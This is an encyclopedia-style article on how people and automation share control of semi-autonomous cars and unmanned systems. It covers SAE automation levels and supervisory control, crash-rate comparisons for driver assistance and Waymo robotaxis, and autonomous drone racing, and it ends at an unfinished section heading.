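# Human-automation integration in semi-autonomous vehicles and unmanned systems

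## How people and machines divide the work of driving and flying

People and automation share the work of operating semi-autonomous cars and unmanned systems. An unmanned system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no operator aboard, whether a person steers it by radio or its own software does. Some people watch the machine and correct it, some stand by to take over, some advise it from an office, and some direct several machines at once. Human-automation integration is the study and design of these arrangements. Its central decision, which engineers call function allocation, is which tasks go to the person and which to the machine, and when.

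Pilots supervised autopilots, and plant operators supervised automatic controllers, decades before a production car could steer itself. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from their work.

### Sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting

Operating any vehicle takes four kinds of work: sensing the surroundings, interpreting them, deciding what to do, and acting on the controls. Two machines can split this work with a person in very different ways, even if both are called "self-driving" or both have an "autopilot."

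In a car with hands-free highway assistance, cameras and radar detect lane lines and nearby vehicles while the driver watches the same road. Software interprets part of the scene, such as the gap to the car in front, but the driver has to catch whatever it misses, perhaps a mattress in the lane or a police officer waving traffic aside. The software chooses the speed and the position in the lane, while the driver chooses the destination and judges whether to use the system on that stretch of road. The software does nearly all the steering and braking until the driver takes over.

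To inspect a bridge with a small camera drone, the operator draws a route on a tablet. The autopilot then uses satellite positioning and motion sensors to work out where the aircraft is, and adjusts each rotor many times a second, far faster than a person could. The operator still has to interpret the photographs, decide whether a dark line is a crack, and send the drone back for a closer picture. The operator or a colleague usually also has to watch for other aircraft.

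Software carries out most of the car's actions and almost all of the drone's flying. The driver and the car's software both interpret the same scene, and the driver's interpretation serves as a check on the software's. The drone operator does almost all of the interpretation that the inspection depends on.

### The six levels of driving automation

For cars, the usual shorthand is a six-level scale that SAE International, an association of engineers, has published since 2014. The current definitions, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), cover steering, speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not the choice of whether, when and where to travel.

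Ways of dividing the driving between a person and a machine are classified mainly by who watches the road and who is the fallback. The fallback is the party that must resume driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop when the system fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
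| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when asked | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
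| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

The two questions do not distinguish all the levels. The driver has both jobs at Levels 0, 1 and 2, which differ only in how much of the steering and speed control the system performs. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the system works. The levels also cover only sustained automation, so a car with automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, is still at Level 0. A car with conventional cruise control is also at Level 0, because the cruise control holds a set speed regardless of the traffic.

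A Level 2 driver must supervise throughout, while a Level 3 driver may stop watching but must stay receptive. SAE explains the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can notice without monitoring it. The Level 3 driver must respond to a takeover request, the vehicle's signal to resume control, and the car must keep driving for at least several seconds after giving it. The driver must also respond to an obvious fault, such as a burst tire, even without a request.

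At Level 4, nobody needs to respond. If a passenger is asleep when the highway ends, the car performs a minimal risk maneuver, which may mean pulling onto the shoulder or stopping where it is. Some Level 3 cars can do this some of the time, but SAE does not count them as Level 4 because their designers still rely on a person in the other cases.

### Operating conditions

A level of driving automation means little without the system's "operational design domain", the places, speeds, weather and traffic that the engineers designed it for. SAE's examples include a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph, and a truck that runs by day along a fixed route from a seaport to a distribution center 30 miles away. The limits can reflect business decisions as well as technical ones.

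Under SAE's definitions, every Level 3 or 4 system must monitor its own limits and block operation outside them. Level 1 and 2 systems have no such requirement, so the driver must decide when using one is appropriate. A driver who misjudges the limits of a partial automation system may get no warning.

A higher level of automation can be easier to engineer when the operating conditions are simpler. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car that must handle mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build.

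A car with a higher automation level can do less of the driving than one with a lower level. BMW's Level 3 option worked only on motorways with physically separated carriageways, at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. It was in effect a traffic-jam system, but the driver could attend to something else while it was driving. Mercedes-Benz's newest system is only Level 2, so the driver must always watch the road, yet the driver can enter an address and have the car handle most of the trip. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* describes a test on the streets of San Francisco in which the system coped with far more than expected.

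### Why a single level can mislead

According to SAE International, its levels of driving automation are labels rather than a ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. The levels are never fractional, although carmakers now advertise "Level 2+" and "Level 2++". They apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intended to build, because no test or set of tests could establish it conclusively. The level describes what the person is supposed to do, which is a poor guide to what the person does. For example, a Level 3 driver who falls asleep is still, by definition, the fallback.

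Any one-dimensional scale has a deeper problem, which psychologists and engineers who study automation had encountered before SAE published its levels. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten steps for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, or gives the person a limited time to veto it. At the top, it acts without consulting anyone. The scale became very influential, but it mostly describes who decides and leaves out who gathered the information and who made sense of it.

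Sheridan later helped to correct this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which proposed four separate scales, one for each stage of handling information: acquiring it, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic independently of the others, so a system has a profile instead of a single level. The bridge-inspection drone scores high on carrying out actions and low on analyzing its camera images. A collision-warning system has the opposite profile, since it senses and analyzes automatically but leaves the braking to the driver. SAE puts a car with that warning system at Level 0, the same level as a car with no automated features.

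The profile matters because automating different stages affects the operator differently. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. They wanted designers to judge a proposed division of work first by its effects on the operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency, and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. A fairly unreliable aid may be acceptable if it only highlights things for a person to check, but the same error rate could be intolerable in a system that acts on its output automatically.

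The model is a framework for asking questions and does not compute the right answer. It also fits some current software only loosely. When a neural network turns camera images almost directly into a path for the car, an outsider may struggle to tell where the analysis ends and the decision begins. The stages still help describe the human's role, since one can always ask which of the four jobs remain for the person. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, went further in 2012 and urged the military to stop trying to define levels of autonomy.

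### Supervisory control and situation awareness

The driver of a hands-free car and the operator of a drone both perform what Sheridan called supervisory control. A person sets goals, watches and intervenes, while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. This kind of control comes in two forms. In one, the machine runs continuously and the person steps in when something looks wrong, as in the car. In the other, the person gives an instruction, and the machine carries it out, reports back and waits for the next one, as in much drone work.

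Supervisory control has a practical advantage at a distance because the vehicle makes the fast corrections itself. A slow radio link then delays new instructions but does not make the vehicle unstable. When a person steers directly over the same link, every correction is delayed.

Supervisors need an accurate picture of events they are not controlling. This is called situation awareness, and the engineer Mica Endsley's standard description divides it into three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A driver who looks up from a phone at a takeover request sees orange cones instantly, but takes longer to understand that the lane is about to close and to anticipate that the van alongside will not make room. The driver can have both hands on the wheel before anticipating what the van will do. People are also poor at staying vigilant over a machine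 that almost always gets things right, so their picture may be out of date before anything goes wrong.

### Four roles for the person

Most of the research on these vehicles concerns one of four human roles.

In a car with partial automation, the driver watches the road throughout. This is the most common arrangement on sale, and it is spreading. General Motors, Ford and Tesla sell such systems. Bierenkoven reported that Mercedes is giving selected owners in California early access to its address-to-address system in December 2026, with the rest of the United States to follow in spring 2027. The technology is also moving into cheaper vehicles. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, described a hands-free Ford system intended for an electric pickup costing $28,350.

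At Level 3, the driver is on call and may do something else until the car requests a takeover. Mercedes introduced a Level 3 system in 2022 and dropped it in January 2026. BMW launched its own in March 2024 for an extra 6,000 euros and planned to end it with the updated 7 Series in late April 2026. heise online reported that BMW cited limited benefit to customers and weak demand. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), both companies found the technology expensive and usable in only a few situations.

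Other carmakers are still moving toward it. Volkswagen received a permit to test Level 3 cars in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to begin deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system, first on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and later on its large SUVs, pickups and crossovers (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). So in late 2026, the clearest examples of this role are a discontinued option and products not yet released.

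A remote assistant helps a driverless car that cannot resolve a situation by itself. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the assistant supplies a new path around roadworks. The car does all the driving in both cases, which distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, where a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes. Waymo, which has carried passengers in driverless taxis since 2020, employs such assistants. At the start of December 2026, Walford reported that a fully driverless service had just opened on the Las Vegas Strip and that robotaxi fleets were expanding on three continents.

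The fourth role is the operator of several vehicles, who assigns tasks to a group of drones, ground robots or boats and deals with whichever needs attention. At the drone delivery company Wing, for example, one pilot oversees many aircraft that fly their routes automatically. Military planners want the same arrangement for surveillance and combat. The number of vehicles one person can direct effectively is called the operator's fan-out, and it depends heavily on how often each vehicle needs help.

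These roles are not always distinct. A driver on call becomes an ordinary driver within seconds of a takeover request, and a remote assistant who handles queries from a whole fleet has some of the same workload problems as a drone operator.

### Semi-autonomous and driverless vehicles

A semi-autonomous vehicle needs a person to do part of the safety-critical work while it moves, either by watching or by standing ready to take over. A driverless (Level 4) vehicle does all of this work itself, though it may request help from a remote assistant when it is stuck. It must reach a safe state even if no one responds.

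An empty driver's seat does not indicate how automated a vehicle is. Under SAE's definitions, a Level 3 car can operate with nobody aboard if a person at a remote desk is ready to take over, and a remotely driven car may involve no automation at all. SAE discourages the words "self-driving" and "unmanned" for road vehicles partly because they make these cases hard to tell apart.

A driverless taxi's crash record reflects its software, its operating conditions and the company's remote staff. The record of a partially automated (Level 2) car reflects both the software and the driver, including how attentive the driver was. A good safety record for robotaxis is therefore weak evidence that owners of hands-free cars are safer, and a crash in which an inattentive owner trusted a Level 2 system is weak evidence against robotaxis.

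SAE International classifies test vehicles by the level of automation the company is working toward, so a prototype robotaxi with a safety driver counts as Level 4. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver, whose job was to monitor the automation, whatever level its designers intended.

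## How automated cars compare with human drivers in crash records

Automatic emergency braking roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the back of another. Partial automation (Level 2) has no clear benefit beyond that. Driverless cars have by far the best record of the three, but almost all the evidence comes from one company, Waymo, on city streets. The main difficulty in all this research is counting the same kinds of crash for both groups of cars being compared and finding out how far each group drove.

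### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car's sensors detect an imminent collision, and the driver does everything else. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator NHTSA, published *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* in 2025. The study matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

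PARTS used the number of cars struck from behind as a stand-in for distance traveled, which was unknown. Cars that are driven more are struck more often, and the method assumes that emergency braking does not change how often this happens. Among cars with emergency braking, 115,248 had struck the vehicle ahead and 364,432 had been struck from behind, a ratio of 0.32. The ratio for cars without it was 0.76. The ratio was therefore 58% lower for cars with emergency braking, but those cars are also newer and differ in other ways. After adjusting for these differences, PARTS estimated a reduction of 49%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 48% to 50%.

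The share of relevant crashes that the system prevented rose from 46% in cars of model years 2015–2017 to 52% in those of 2021–2023. It works less well in the dark, on wet or curved roads, and when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle or a large truck. The version that detects pedestrians prevented 9% of the relevant crashes (interval 3% to 14%). The raw counts for that feature imply a 26% reduction, so most of the apparent benefit came from other differences between the cars. PARTS knew whether a car had each feature, but not whether the driver had left it switched on.

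In a newer study, GM (2026) and the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) matched about 12 million GM vehicles to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. Reductions in injury crashes ranged from 14% for lane keeping assistance to 57% for emergency braking, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). GM supplied the equipment records, and UMTRI (2026) described its estimates as independent.

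Insurance claims show smaller effects. Insurers fund both the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyzes claims, and its sister body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which studies crashes and tests cars. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports HLDI's comparison of Mazdas from model years 2015–2023. Emergency braking alone cut claims for damage to other people's property by 13%. This is far below 49% because these claims also cover parking-lot scrapes and other crashes that forward emergency braking does not address. The largest bundle of features cut the claims by 39%. That bundle included automatic braking in reverse, which prevents many parking-lot collisions. It also included a newer version of the forward system, so HLDI could not credit the whole reduction to the added features.

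### Partial automation

In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute studied insurance claims for Nissan Rogues and several BMW models to see whether partial automation, which steers and controls speed continuously, makes a car safer if it already has emergency braking and lane departure prevention. Lane departure prevention steers only briefly, when the car drifts out of its lane. Emergency braking cut property damage claims by 8% on the Nissans and 13% on the BMWs. BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, had 25% fewer claims. Adding lane centering, the continuous steering part of partial automation, did not reduce claims further for either make.

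Drivers mostly use these systems on highways, but claims data could not isolate highway crashes. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, therefore used police reports from 17 states to study only the same vehicles' rear-end and lane departure crashes on highways. She also found that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar. That could explain the 25% figure, so she excluded BMW's rear-end crashes.

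Nissan Rogues with partial automation had fewer crashes than Rogues with only crash avoidance features, but other differences in the cars or their owners were probably responsible. On highways, Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than those with emergency braking alone, and 25% fewer lane departure crashes than those with lane departure prevention alone. Both results were on the edge of statistical significance. Cicchino found larger differences, 43% and 31%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system and much of it does not work. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because the highway lane departure difference was greatest at night.

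This check is not conclusive. Cicchino had each group's total mileage but could not split it by road type. If people who buy partial automation do more of their driving on highways, her method would understate the system's benefit on highways and overstate it on local roads. The BMW result was also imprecise. Lane departure crashes were 11% lower with partial automation, but the interval ran from 32% lower to 17% higher. Both manufacturers have since replaced these early systems.

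Even a very good system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. Rear-end and unintentional lane departure crashes on interstates made up 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021. A system used for half of interstate miles could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents many of those. Drivers often use these systems less than that. In one study that Cicchino cites, owners of 28% of the GM vehicles with Super Cruise, a hands-free system, never turned it on.

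Cadillac drivers in another study, however, braked hard less often with Super Cruise engaged than when driving manually in similar conditions. Less hard braking might mean fewer crashes, but a comparison of highway crashes in GM cars with and without Super Cruise found no meaningful difference. IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). The crash data so far fit that description, although a modest benefit or harm could have gone undetected. Investigations of individual crashes, such as the NHTSA probe of Tesla's Full Self-Driving mentioned in Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), can establish how a crash happened but not how often such cars crash.

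### From 1,692 federal reports to 64 crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen while their automation is engaged or within 30 seconds of its use. Until June 2025, the rule covered almost any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold, usually $1,000, and about half of all crashes are never reported to the police. Comparing reported crashes per mile would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

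In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024.

| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reports | – | 1,692 |
| Duplicates and updates | 715 | 977 |
| Off public roads, not a crash, or automation not engaged | 239 | 738 |
| Description too incomplete to judge | 2 | 736 |
| Too minor for a reasonable person to report | 577 | 159 |
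| Other companies' vehicles | 70 | 89 |
| Waymo vehicles with a human supervisor | 25 | 64 |

The three researchers cut the count from 736 incidents to 159 by asking of each one, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police," ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. They could not rely on repair costs, because a light knock can break a costly sensor. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers usually judged the incident unlikely to reach the police. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both, which made the driverless cars' record look worse.

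Deciding which incidents to count is subjective. The sample included 372 incidents involving Waymo cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and the researchers counted 64 of them. At the human crash rate, the same mileage would have produced about 203 police-reported crashes. Waymo's count would match the human figure only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the other 308 incidents.

The reports provide a partial check, since they mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" incidents across all companies, 42% of the "maybe" incidents and 16% of the rejected ones. Adding back 16% of Waymo's rejected incidents would give about 113 crashes, which is still 44% fewer than expected for human drivers.

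### The crash rate and its uncertainty

Waymo's cars drove 49.957 million miles without a human driver in the study period. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same four urban areas and were involved in police-reported crashes 901,525 times. Both figures exclude freeways.

- Waymo's rate: 64 ÷ 49.957 = 1.28 crashes per million miles
- Human rate: 901,525 ÷ 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles
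- Expected Waymo crashes at the human rate: 4.06 × 49.957 = 203
- Rate ratio: 64 ÷ 203 = 0.32, or 68% fewer

Even if the cars and roads stayed the same, the number of crashes in another 50 million miles would probably differ from 64. Counts of rare, independent events are usually modeled with a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. For 64 crashes that is about 8, which gives a rough 95% interval of 48 to 80 (64 ± 1.96 × 8). The exact calculation, which allows for the distribution's slight skew, gives 49.3 to 81.7. Dividing both ends by 203, the number of crashes expected at the human rate, gives a rate ratio of 0.24 to 0.40, or a reduction of 60% to 76%. Teoh and colleagues used a slightly different method and got 0.25 to 0.40. The random error in the human count is only about 0.1%, so it hardly affects the result.

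The interval covers only chance. It does not cover mistakes in judging the reports, errors in the mileage or differences between the roads.

It is also easy to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the example of the United States in 2022, when police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. A fleet that drove as well as people would look almost twice as dangerous if compared with the first. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by counting each human driver's involvement in a crash.

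Waymo supplied its own mileage. Federal rules do not require companies to publish it, and IIHS has no independent count. But Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven 15.8 million miles, less than a third of what the company reported. The human mileage is also uncertain. The federal estimate for Phoenix fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, although police-reported crashes barely changed. Teoh and colleagues suspected a data error or a change in state reporting, and found that the drop made little difference to their conclusions.

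### Results by city

The 68% figure combines data from four very different areas. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, and about a third were in the San Francisco area, compared with only 12% of the human miles. Applying each area's human rate to the miles Waymo drove there gives a fairer total. The intervals in this table use the same exact Poisson method as above.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
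|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 130.7 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38.4 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 20.7 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | +4% | −87% to +274% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 191.8 | −67% | −74% to −57% |

The different mix of cities therefore accounts for slightly less than two percentage points of the result, before rounding. Austin's two crashes are too few to support a useful conclusion.

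Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself, but the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts, so the 35% figure may understate Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. The Phoenix comparison may overstate it. Arizona's damage threshold for police reports was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which could inflate the number of minor human crashes on record. Injury crashes do not depend on that threshold, and Waymo's rate of those in Phoenix was still 81% lower than the human rate.

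### Crash types and injuries

Waymo's clearest advantage was that its vehicles rarely hit the car in front. This happened twice in two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo vehicles 13 times, which was 40% below the human rate, but the uncertainty interval ran from 65% lower to 3% higher. Rates were 85% lower for single-vehicle crashes and 61% lower for side-impact and angle crashes. The researchers judged that a Waymo vehicle was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

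Too few crashes involved pedestrians or cyclists to show whether automated cars have these crashes more or less often than human drivers. One crash involved a pedestrian. Three involved cyclists, compared with about 2.5 expected at the human rate, and the data are compatible with a cyclist crash rate anywhere from 62% below the human rate to more than three times as high.

Waymo's vehicles had 14 injury crashes, 81% fewer than the roughly 74 expected from human drivers. But 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty vehicle, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. Only 6 of those 31 crashes caused an injury or had an unknown severity, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes involving occupied vehicles. If the rate for empty vehicles had matched the rate for occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 such crashes, or 0.58 per million miles. The human rate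 on the same measure is 1.71, so the reduction would still be about 66%.

A car traveling without passengers has nobody aboard to injure, which is a real benefit. Teoh and colleagues pointed out that extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel out this benefit, and a rate per mile would not show that.

### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, covering 56.7 million miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo, they found that its cars had 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

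Waymo has since reported 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death at 170 million miles, and 94% fewer at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Its newest figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, show 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death and 82% fewer with any reported injury. These are running totals, so each includes all the crashes and miles in the previous ones and does not separately confirm them.

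The newest serious-injury figure is based on 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected under Waymo's benchmark. With so few crashes, the Poisson interval for the reduction runs from 85% to 99%. The result for any injury is based on many more crashes, about 183 compared with 1,024 expected.

Waymo's 82% reduction is almost the same as the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found, but their methods differ greatly. Waymo counts every crash with an alleged injury, including minor complaints that IIHS would have set aside, so it reports a higher rate for its own cars, 0.67 per million miles compared with 0.28 in the IIHS study. It also uses a much higher rate for human drivers, 3.77 compared with 1.49. Part of the difference comes from an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which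 tend to be denser and more dangerous. For San Francisco alone, its human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles, compared with the IIHS figure of 1.27 for the wider urban area.

Both of Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but the size of the benefit depends on them. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Comparing Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 with the unadjusted IIHS human rate of 1.49 gives a reduction of about 55%. This comparison is deliberately harsh because it counts minor injuries for Waymo but not for human drivers and ignores where Waymo's cars drive. The two rates also cover different periods.

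Airbag deployments provide another check, because they depend little on who decides to file a report and do not require anyone to be aboard. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes than human drivers in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. Empty cars or minor complaints are unlikely to explain this difference.

The larger dataset also provides more evidence about cyclists. Waymo counted 9 crashes with cyclist injuries, 86% fewer than the 65 its benchmark predicted. The low number of cyclist crashes per mile is encouraging, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. At the IIHS human rate for police-reported cyclist crashes, the same mileage would produce only about 14, and 9 is not statistically distinguishable from that.

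Front-to-rear collisions showed the smallest improvement among common injury crashes, at 48%. They made up 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. The IIHS results suggest that in most of them another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle, which better driving software can only partly prevent.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that this average is far too low a standard for automated cars. Teoh and colleagues wrote, more cautiously, that having fewer crashes than people does not by itself make a driverless car "safe." The average is still the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing an ordinary car trip with a robotaxi trip, but a sober, attentive driver is a better standard for judging how well the software drives.

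Researchers can count crashes involving drunk drivers, but nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers travel, so a crash rate for sober drivers is hard to calculate. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but only in collision-avoidance tests, not in crash rates.

Most of Waymo's advantage in liability claims remains when it is compared with people driving recent cars, many of which have features such as emergency braking. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall. Compared with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

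A rough calculation from the crash data supports the same conclusion. In the IIHS study, human drivers rear-ended another car in two-vehicle crashes 0.43 times per million miles. If none of their cars had automatic emergency braking, adding it to all of them would cut the rate to about 0.22. Waymo's rate was 0.04, based on only two crashes.

### Freeways, fatal crashes and other companies

Waymo did not carry passengers on freeways without a driver during the IIHS study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data too. This makes the comparison fair but leaves no result for freeways. The city-street result can't be applied to freeways, because human drivers crash less per mile there. Cicchino noted that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes. Waymo's newest published comparison also uses a human benchmark for surface streets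 only, and the company halted its US freeway rides in November 2026 after a California ban, according to CBT News.

The comparisons also omit some driving conditions and match others only roughly. The cities in Waymo's data have little snow, and neither IIHS nor Waymo could match the human miles by time of day. Analysts have objected that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). This restriction limits where the results apply but does not undermine them for the streets where Waymo operates.

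Fatal crashes are harder to assess because they are rare. The IIHS study found none involving a driverless Waymo. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, which implies 1.1 in 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of recording none over that distance. Over 271.3 million miles the expected number is about six, so the data are only now becoming large enough to detect a big difference. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

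Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results help explain how driverless cars could save lives, but they depend on the company's own reconstructions. A simulation of old crashes also cannot include new kinds of mistakes that the software might introduce.

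Nobody can yet say whether other companies' driverless cars do as well as Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a former competitor owned by General Motors, to be possibly reportable. They had no suitable mileage figures for Cruise, so they could not calculate its crash rate, and the 68% figure includes none of its crashes or miles. Cruise's cars were, or might have been, the main contributor in 22% of the 41 crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, a difference that could easily be chance. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

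## Where unmanned and automated aircraft and vessels outperform human operators

The evidence on aircraft and vessels is patchier than that on cars. It consists of races against champion pilots, accident records, counts of pilots saved, a few staged dogfights and some very long voyages. Automated drones can now fly a known indoor course faster than the best human pilots, although they are less reliable when they must depend on their own sensors. Automatic systems also land large drones and pull fighter aircraft out of dives. At sea, the main advantage of unmanned vessels is endurance, and no crew is at risk if one sinks.

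### Swift against three champions

Drone racing allows an unusually direct comparison of people and software, because both can fly similar aircraft around the same course. Human pilots wear goggles that show live video from the drone and steer it by radio through a series of gates. The drones fly at 60 to 100 mph, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*. Software was very bad at racing until recently. The top speed at the first autonomous race, in 2016, was 0.6 meters per second, slower than a walk. In 2019 the two best teams still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot.

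In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced an autonomous system called Swift against three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-meter course with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practice and flew drones that matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race beat the best human time by half a second.

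Swift won 15 of 25 races. If the races were independent, the 95% interval for its chance of winning would run from 39% to 79%, which is compatible with an even match. Swift lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two because the human flew faster.

Swift must work out where it is before it can steer. A motion sensor measures the drone's acceleration and rotation, and software combines these readings with how features shift between camera images to estimate position, speed and orientation. Small errors in this estimate build up, so a neural network also finds the corners of the gates in the images. Swift has a map of the course, so it can work out where the camera is from how a gate appears. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merges the two estimates and gives more weight to the less uncertain one.

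A second, much smaller network, the control policy, turns the result into commands for thrust and rotation, the same ones a human pilot gives. Kaufmann and colleagues trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. It earned reward for progress toward the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view, which makes the position estimate more accurate.

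Real drones do not behave exactly like simulated ones, so the team flew the drone around the real course while external motion-capture cameras recorded its position. The team used the recordings to measure errors in the onboard estimates and the simulated physics, then added these errors to the simulator and trained the policy further. During the races, Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer.

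Swift had some physical advantages over the human pilots. Its delay between sensing and acting was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 22 meters per second, about the top speed on that course, a drone travels 0.9 meters in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 meters in 220. Swift also had a motion sensor that measured the drone's acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. The pilots had better video, with 120 images per second to Swift's 30.

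The prepared course left out much of what makes flying difficult. The gates stayed where the map showed them, and the hall looked as it had during training. A change in the lighting could have made Swift fail. Swift had no training in recovering from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies. It also had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. In Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon, who studies small drones at Delft University of Technology, listed wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other drones among the unsolved problems.

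### The Abu Dhabi races

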